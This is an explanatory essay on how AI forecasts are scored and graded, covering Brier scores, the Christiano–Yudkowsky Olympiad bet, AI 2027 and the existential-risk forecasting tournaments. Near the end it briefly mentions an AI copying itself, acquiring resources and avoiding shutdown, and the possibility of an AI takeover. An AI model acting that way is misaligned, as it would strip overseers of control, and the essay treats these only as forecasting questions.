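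(p₂ − p₁)² − [p₁(1 − p₁) − p₂(1 − p₂)] = (2p₁ − 1)(p₁ − p₂)

The average of p₂ must equal p₁, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Two coin tosses illustrate the rule. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the credence drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

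Now take a forecaster who follows the question of whether Congress will pass a certain AI law this year. Her forecasts run 30%, 60%, 25%, 70%, 20%, and finally 0% when the year ends without the law. Her movement is

0.3² + 0.35² + 0.45² + 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.705

Her initial uncertainty was 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, so she moved more than three times as much as a rational forecaster would on average. That alone doesn't show she was irrational, since there may have been a lot of dramatic news. A rational forecaster's movement must average 0.21 and can never be negative, so she could move this much up to 30% of the time. But if her movement averaged 0.7 over a hundred unrelated questions that all started at 30%, she would almost certainly be overreacting to the news or forgetting what she knew before it.

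Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Those who revised heavily on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a personal habit. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing the test once the researchers removed very short-term fluctuations.

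The test is harder to use on AI catastrophe. Carlsmith's change from 5% to about 10% is a single revision, and it increased his uncertainty. If hundreds of people with low estimates raised them in the same month, but all in response to one new chatbot, their revisions would be weak evidence of a shared error because they would count as little more than a single observation. The test also doesn't work on predicted dates, such as the *AI 2027* dates that have been revised several times, because an expected date isn't confined to a fixed range the way a probability is confined to 0% to 100%. Augenblick and Rabin show that without such limits, any sequence of expected values could come from a rational forecaster.

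### Contradictions in machine forecasts

Consistency is easier to test in a language model than in a person, who will tire of answering the same question in a dozen forms. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) describes a system that takes a forecasting question, generates others logically related to it, and puts them all to a model. In one check, the model gives the probability that an event will happen and, separately, the probability that it won't. In another, it answers a reworded version of the question. The system scores each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's answers, as the bookmaker did with Maya.

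GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, failed the check on opposites 43% of the time on questions drawn from the news, and the check on rewording 27% of the time. The researchers then adjusted its answers to each question and its opposite to make them consistent. After four rounds, it failed the check on opposites 9% of the time. Failures on the rewording check rose to 36% after one round, then fell to 17% after four.

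Among the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, those with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. The checks are therefore a useful early warning, especially for questions that won't resolve for years. But removing contradictions from a particular model's forecasts won't necessarily make them much more accurate. A model that answered 50% to everything would pass the checks on opposites and rewording, even though its answers carried no information. It would fail a check like the one Maya failed, because 50% of 50% is 25%, but a model whose forecasts were fully consistent and still wrong would pass that check too.

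Making forecasts coherent can guarantee a better score, but the guaranteed gain may be small. Suppose a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite. Its two Brier scores add up to 0.52 whichever happens. Changing both answers to 50% lowers the total to 0.50, and lower is better. A model with enough information to answer 90% and 10% would have a total of 0.02 if the outcome it favored happened.

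## Scoring forecasts once outcomes are known

A model that answers 50% to everything can pass some consistency checks, but comparing its answers with outcomes shows that they are uninformative. Forecasting tournaments score each answer once its question resolves, meaning that the question's stated rules settle what happened. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so the same forecast scores 0.36 or 1.20. Lower scores are better on both measures.

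Both rules reward forecasters for stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks a bill has a 70% chance of passing. The table shows her expected score for each forecast she might give. The last column uses a simpler rule, the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome.

| Answer | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
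| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 |

Under the plain gap she does best by pretending to be certain. Under the other two rules she does best by saying 70%. In general, someone whose credence is p and who answers r should expect a Brier score of

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The p(1 − p) term comes from her uncertainty, and she can't avoid it. The (r − p)² term is the penalty for reporting an r that differs from her p, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The expected logarithmic score, −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), is also lowest when r equals p.

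The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most over rare events. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.998, and one who gave it 0.001% gets 0.99998, which is almost the same. Their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 11.5. The logarithmic score is therefore the better choice when it matters whether a risk was one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand.

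Neither scoring rule guarantees honest forecasts if only the winner gets a prize. With hundreds of entrants, a forecaster may need an extreme score to come first, and giving extreme answers is the way to get one. The forecasting site Metaculus reduces this incentive in its seasonal Cup by dividing the prize money among human entrants in proportion to their points.

### Calibration and telling events apart

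A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is useful, but even an uninformed forecaster can achieve it. Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, of which 50 happen. Ana gives every event a 50% chance. Ben gives 90% to 50 events, of which 45 happen, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 happen. Cara sorts the events as Ben does but is underconfident, giving 70% and 30% instead.

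| | Calibration error | Ability to tell events apart | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Cara | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The Brier score here is 0.25 plus the forecaster's calibration error, minus a measure of how well she tells events apart. The 0.25 reflects how mixed the outcomes were. Cara's calibration error is the square of the 20-point gap between her forecasts and how often the events happened. Her measure for telling events apart is the square of the 40-point gap between the rate in each of her groups and the overall rate of 50%. Ana is better calibrated than Cara but much less useful, because her answers give no information, while anyone who knows Cara's record can read her 70% as 90%.

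Superforecasters are people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could separate events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

Scores differ little between good forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. A calibrated forecaster would score 0.081 if always about 91% sure and 0.101 if always about 89% sure. Such comparisons also require forecasters to answer the same questions, because a mediocre forecaster of easy events will get a better score than an excellent forecaster of hard ones.

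### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano have disagreed for years about how suddenly AI will become powerful. In November 2021 they found one question that would be settled within a few years and on which their views led to different probabilities. The question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. The Olympiad is a yearly contest of six hard problems for the best school-age mathematicians. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records his forecast as 8% and Yudkowsky's as more than 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

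An existing challenge required developers to release the AI as open source before the contest began. Yudkowsky dropped this condition and forecast only that the capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano said he would concede whether the AI wrote its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check, according to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a discussion on the prediction site Manifold.

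In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold, according to the team's announcement, which Willison reproduced on his blog. The model would have failed the open-source condition because OpenAI had not released it. It counted under the looser terms, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

He had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which under his rule was usually problem six. OpenAI's model could not solve problem six, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for this question, so we can't use it to compare the two men's forecasts.

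### How far the result should move us

Yudkowsky gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did. The likelihood ratio is therefore

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

Someone who trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally beforehand, and who treated their probabilities of an AI winning gold (16% and 8%) as the rival hypotheses, should now give Yudkowsky 67% and Christiano 33%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which would have moved equal trust only to 52% for Christiano and 48% for Yudkowsky. Christiano described the stakes as one bit (a doubling of the odds) if Yudkowsky won and an eighth of a bit if Christiano won.

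The Brier scores, where lower is better, show why this result is weak evidence. Christiano scored 0.85 and Yudkowsky 0.71. A forecast of 50% would have beaten both with 0.25, but one question gives no good reason to rely on 50% forecasts next time.

Before the contest, the expected evidence from the question was even less. If Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, there was a 16% chance of one bit of evidence in his favour and an 84% chance of about 0.13 bits against him, for an average gain of 0.05 bits. At that rate, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in his favour would take almost 90 independent questions of the same kind.

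A commenter on Christiano's post thought that even doubling the odds was far too strong, and proposed a ratio of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed. He and Yudkowsky had each thought about the Olympiad for a few hours at most, but people want to know whose general outlook on AI is right, and either outlook might have allowed other forecasts. If someone who shared Christiano's outlook could as easily have said 12%, and someone who shared Yudkowsky's could have said 14%, the ratio for the outlooks is only 14 / 12, or about 1.17. A reader who had trusted both outlooks equally would then give Yudkowsky's 54% and Christiano's 46%.

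Christiano wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his other views. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. Readers could later check whether he changed his views as much as he had said he would.

More bets would have helped, but Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find any. They looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he would also be taking a risk, but found none that would resolve in time. Yudkowsky pointed to outcomes that he thought fitted Christiano's picture better than his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noted that Yudkowsky would find it hard to collect before the world ended. When the Olympiad result came in, one reader admitted to having lost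 track of which theories had led to the disagreement.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* contains far more predictions to grade. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published it in April 2025 with Lifland and other members of the AI Futures Project. In it, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to greatly speed up AI research, and superintelligence follows within about a year.

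Before co-writing AI 2027, Kokotajlo was known for a 2021 forecast of the next five years of AI. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by another of the scenario's co-authors, judged most of that forecast right. The forecast placed American limits on chip exports in 2024, when they came in 2022, and predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never arrived. This is a good record, but people looked back at it because it had turned out well. We would need to know how many others wrote similar forecasts in 2021 to say how much was luck.

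Most predictions in *AI 2027* have a date but no probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project instead compared the pace of real progress with the pace in its scenario. It estimated that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, so what the scenario expected in 12 months would take about 18. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

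The 65% figure combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

In August the authors graded the scenario again. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% as his summary. An outside tracker that follows 53 of the scenario's predictions counted 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track in 2026. The same record can produce a wide range of grades:

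| Method | Grade |
|---|---|
| Authors in February, averaging by type of prediction | 58–66% of the predicted pace |
| Authors in February, averaging 15 separate predictions | 75% (mean) or 84% (median) |
| Authors in August, with a revised list | 70–90% |
| Tracker, all 53 predictions | 51% confirmed, ahead or on track |
| Tracker, without the 9 it calls untestable so far | 61% |
| Tracker, also without the 13 it calls "emerging" | 87% |

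The percentages measure different things. A prediction that comes true two months late is nearly perfect on pace but fails if the grader checks only whether it happened on time. The tracker's figures also depend on how undecided predictions are counted, since it marks only four predictions as behind. Rating a prediction for 2027 as "on track" in 2026 also requires a forecast.

The average score also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 predictions in February concerned computing power, which had grown roughly as expected, so counting each prediction once raised the average. The authors preferred to give each type of prediction equal weight because they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips it uses. This choice is reasonable, and it produced a lower headline score.

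The rise from 65% to about 75% doesn't show that AI sped up by that much, because the list of predictions also changed. The August list left out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor one about SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Measuring a change in pace would require grading the same predictions both times.

Mistakes about the starting point also affect the grade. One of the scenario's most important quantities is uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes the work of AI researchers. After the scenario came out, the nonprofit METR released a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, which led AI Futures Project to lower its estimate of uplift in early 2025. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project said that its estimate for late 2025 was now about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, and that this arguably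 made the grade too harsh.

Suppose forecasters thought that AI made research 1.2 times as fast at the start of the year and predicted 1.4 times by the end, but the true figures were 1.0 and 1.2. Uplift grew by 0.2, as they predicted, but only reached the level where they thought it had started. A grader who looks at growth will give the forecast full marks, while one who looks at the level will see a year's delay. It is best to report both results, because the forecasters were right about growth but wrong about the starting level.

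An error in a graph caused a similar split. METR measures how long a coding task can be, in human working time, before AI starts to fail at it too often. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as the authors' model had implied for the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as the incorrectly drawn curve they had published. Readers who relied on the published curve can fairly use the 0.66 figure.

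### When a miss is more than a delay

Some predictions were wrong in ways that a grade for pace counts only as lateness. The scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and giving priority to acquiring computing power, and the authors concede that this has generally not happened. It also had the leading American company secure against well-resourced criminals and its own disgruntled staff, but they think Anthropic and OpenAI are not. Some dangers came early, though, according to the tracker. Anthropic reported that Mythos had discovered thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before the scenario gave an AI that ability.

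The forecasters' worst quantitative miss was about how much the American public would worry about AI. They suggest they chose the wrong survey question, because AI does seem much more prominent than it did. They may be right, but forecasters rarely look for a better measure when the one they chose makes them look right, so the original miss should stay on the record.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024 that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", is a clearer case of a forecast getting the direction of a trend wrong. After two years, an outside grader judged three of its eight main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secrecy. By mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only three to six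 months behind. One reader objected that they were still well short of the best models. The grader replied that a gap of a few months was the opposite of fading, but conceded that the margin for calling the prediction a clear miss was not huge. The grader would change the verdict back to "open" if the gap grew past about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

### Ahead and behind in the same month

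In November 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that events had moved ahead of its *AI 2027* scenario. METR had guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the rough doubling in the speed of Anthropic's progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put it five months ahead of the scenario.

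The same estimate is also evidence against their own model. Less than three months earlier, the model's most aggressive version gave a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November. If the estimate is right, that forecast has a logarithmic score of more than 3.2, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%.

But the 1.7 is an estimate, not an observed outcome, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the published version had several plausible interpretations, and that the removed evidence included most of what METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the figure that now makes the scenario look too slow.

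That month Ramez Naam argued nearly the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the scenario implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published the same detail. The two verdicts can both be right, because one concerns the speed of research at Anthropic and the other the length of tasks at OpenAI. They conflict if faster research is supposed to require AI that can complete longer tasks.

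### Was the forecast postponed?

Newspapers reported in January 2026 that the forecast had moved later. The Guardian's headline said a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The reports confused a scenario, the most likely year and the median with one another.

A scenario tells one detailed story, so it is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors chose what they thought most likely on the main points, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely, such as the AI's exact goals. A forecaster's most likely year is the year they give the highest probability, and their median is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened.

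A forecast's most likely year and its median year can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the remaining 48% spread over later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is late 2029, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. If a newspaper reports "2027" one year and "2029" the next, the forecast seems to have moved two years later even though the forecaster hasn't changed the probabilities.

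AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes this mistake. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Some reports compared the old most likely year with a new median. Others attributed dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although they came from Lifland's assumptions. The year in the title *AI 2027* probably added to the confusion. The authors accept some of the blame because they had not prominently displayed their old medians or their new most likely year.

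Although "postponed" implied the wrong starting point, the forecasts had moved later. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model did, largely because its estimate of how much AI would help along the way was lower.

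AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August his median was November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance that the date would be later than October 2070. After METR's report in November, the latest update reported a unanimous view that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress.

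Responding to the same report in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people were only catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier. He also reports that Christiano, who was the more cautious party in the Olympiad bet, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

There is nothing wrong with changing a forecast, but frequent changes make it easy to claim success later. The authors could cite the scenario or the November update if AI replaces human researchers in 2027, and the January 2026 medians if that happens in 2031. A fair score would average over every forecast, weighted by how long each one stood. It would also take into account the conditions attached to each forecast. Since August, the authors' forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically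 feasible, so if a government ban prevented this, those forecasts would go unscored rather than be counted as wrong.

### What forecasters missed in 2025

A grade for *AI 2027* also does little to show whether anyone else did better. A survey that the website AI Digest ran at the start of 2025 allows a rough comparison, because 421 people answered the same questions about the end of the year. Most respondents with experience in AI had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

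| Quantity | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
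| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted progress well on research problems and mathematics, but they expected too much on software repair and too little on cybersecurity and computer use. Their largest mistakes were about effects outside the laboratory, where they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern roughly threefold. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based partly on data from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

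The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of several risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, though three questions are very weak evidence. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI removed the category. Any forecast that depends on a company's own ratings can go unresolved for this reason, however the technology develops.

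People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, so the year's results gave almost no reason to trust one group's timelines over the other's. Someone may expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think AGI is decades away because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters.

### AI forecasters as outside judges

Most forecasters in disputes about AI have something at stake. Amodei runs an AI company, and *AI 2027* is graded by the people who wrote it. AI forecasters are now good enough to provide another opinion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus with ten professional human forecasters. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935), compared with 20 points a year earlier.

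The p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could be about 6 points better than the other, but a human lead of 20 points is no longer plausible. Individual people still took the top four places. Adding more AI systems made the AI team worse, and all 274 systems together trailed the professionals by 12 points, so it matters which systems someone in a dispute consults.

An earlier claim of parity was easier to challenge. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) relied on superforecasts collected in 2024 and on a statistical adjustment to bring them up to date. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objected that the human forecasts were two years old. Good Judgment sells the work of human superforecasters, but the objection is sound, and the institute had listed the same weakness.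 The objection doesn't apply to Wilson's professionals, who answered current questions.

An AI forecaster has some advantages over a human expert as a judge between interested parties. Both sides can give it the same evidence and instructions, then check whether rewording the question changes its answer. Its developers can also restrict it to information from before a past event and ask it to forecast that event, which they can't do with a person who remembers what happened. And it can answer hundreds of questions about rare events, which would show whether it exaggerates small risks.

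An AI forecaster can also explain its reasons at length. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI forecasting firms side by side, with the firms' explanations. People who disagree about AI, such as Amodei and Lifland, could agree on questions about when each company's next models will appear and how they will score, and have several AI forecasters answer before the results come in. The forecasts would at least show whether informed outsiders find one side's expectations strange.

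The parties would still have to agree on the questions, and the AI could share their errors. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI firms, says that these systems are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply the rules of probability. Their record also comes from questions that resolve within months. Disputes about an AI company are harder still to judge, because most of these forecasters run on AI companies' own models. A system built on Claude is poorly placed to judge Anthropic, and one built on GPT-6, a competitor's model, is little better. Disputants should therefore ask several systems that rely on different companies' models and closely examine any question where the answers differ.

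## Judging forecasts that cannot be scored in time

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 until 2100, and governments have to decide what to do about AI long before then. In the meantime we can check whether a forecaster does well on questions that resolve sooner, whether informed opponents can change the forecaster's mind, and whether forecasters working separately reach the same answer. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried all three checks, and none has shown whose long-range forecasts to trust.

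### Four months of argument

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction would produce good forecasts that both groups accepted.

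Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, explained its design in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). It had four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's, and wrote down their reasons.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, specialists joined teams of specialists, and everyone could revise.
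3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and specialists had to argue with each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

For questions about the next few years, the organisers set money aside to pay the most accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. A promise of $10 in 2100 would not motivate anyone, so they offered no reward for participants' own estimates on the long-range questions. Instead, they paid participants for predicting what the superforecasters and the specialists would say. They also gave cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful.

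Hadshar and the institute give the final median forecasts about AI. "Extinction" includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000, and "catastrophe" means more than 10% of people die within five years.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe, AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
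| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The two groups gave almost the same probability, about 0.004%, to extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is a usable base rate, so the specialists were not simply gloomier about everything. Both groups also expected advanced AI, the specialists by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060, so they did not disagree mainly about whether it was coming. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

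Months of discussion changed few minds. The specialists' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the specialists' estimate was still eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger doubts that persuasion explains even this change, because the specialists may have been responding to news about AI safety.

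Some of the debate was poor. Karger recalls a specialist who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, and another wanted video calls instead of comment threads. A commenter also cited dropout rates of 51% among the specialists and 19% among the superforecasters.

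Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the specialists had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the risks were too small to be worth forecasting. The medians therefore come from people who were willing to spend months on the subject, and may be too high or too low for specialists or superforecasters as a whole.

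### Thirty-eight answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the institute graded the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to AI achievements that later occurred.

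| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If we treat their forecasts as rival hypotheses, as with Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet on the Olympiad, each of the four results favours the specialists by a factor of between two and four. But all four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one alone. Multiplying the factors, which gives about 65 to 1, would therefore overstate the evidence for the specialists.

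The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The specialists were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

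Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

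The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between the two. The most accurate participants were about as worried about AI, and about each of the other risks, as the least accurate.

This result removes one reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38%. The case for trusting them on AI rested on their record, and in this tournament they did no better than the specialists. The result also weakens the argument that the specialists' 3% is right because they forecast AI progress better.

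This result does not show that short-range skill is irrelevant to long-range forecasts. A sample of 169 people is too small to reliably distinguish a correlation weaker than about 0.15 from zero. A score based on only 38 questions also depends a lot on luck, which makes any real correlation look weaker than it is. The score also combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so it could obscure a link between predicting AI progress well and fearing it.

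A bigger problem is that worried and unworried participants made similar short-range forecasts, so the outcomes could hardly favour either group. Suppose worried people give an AI result a 22% chance and unworried people give it 20%. If it happens, the evidence favours the worried group by a factor of only 1.1. It would take more than 30 such independent results in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1.

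Some questions that resolve in 2030 will provide more evidence. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has long warned about superintelligence, will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. A yes would favour the specialists by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one. Even a yes would mainly be evidence about how fast AI develops, and only indirect evidence about whether it will kill anyone.

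### Looking for a question that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and AI as the only subject. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the worried participants. This time the participants had video calls. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

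Both groups forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said this was because politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics had not persuaded them of this. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap.

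The institute also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. To value a crux, we need the probability that the event in question happens and the person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe if it does and if it doesn't. In the institute's example, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% thinks a reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, these estimates average 25%, as coherence requires.

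Before learning the answer to the crux question, this person should expect a logarithmic score of 0.562 on whether the catastrophe will happen. Lower scores are better, and learning the answer would reduce the score to 0.533 on average. Knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would reduce it to zero, so the answer to the crux question is worth about 5% as much as that knowledge. At least half the participants on each side found a question worth 5–10% or more by this measure.

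A question can inform both sides without bringing them closer together. The best one for narrowing the gap was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or by about 5%.

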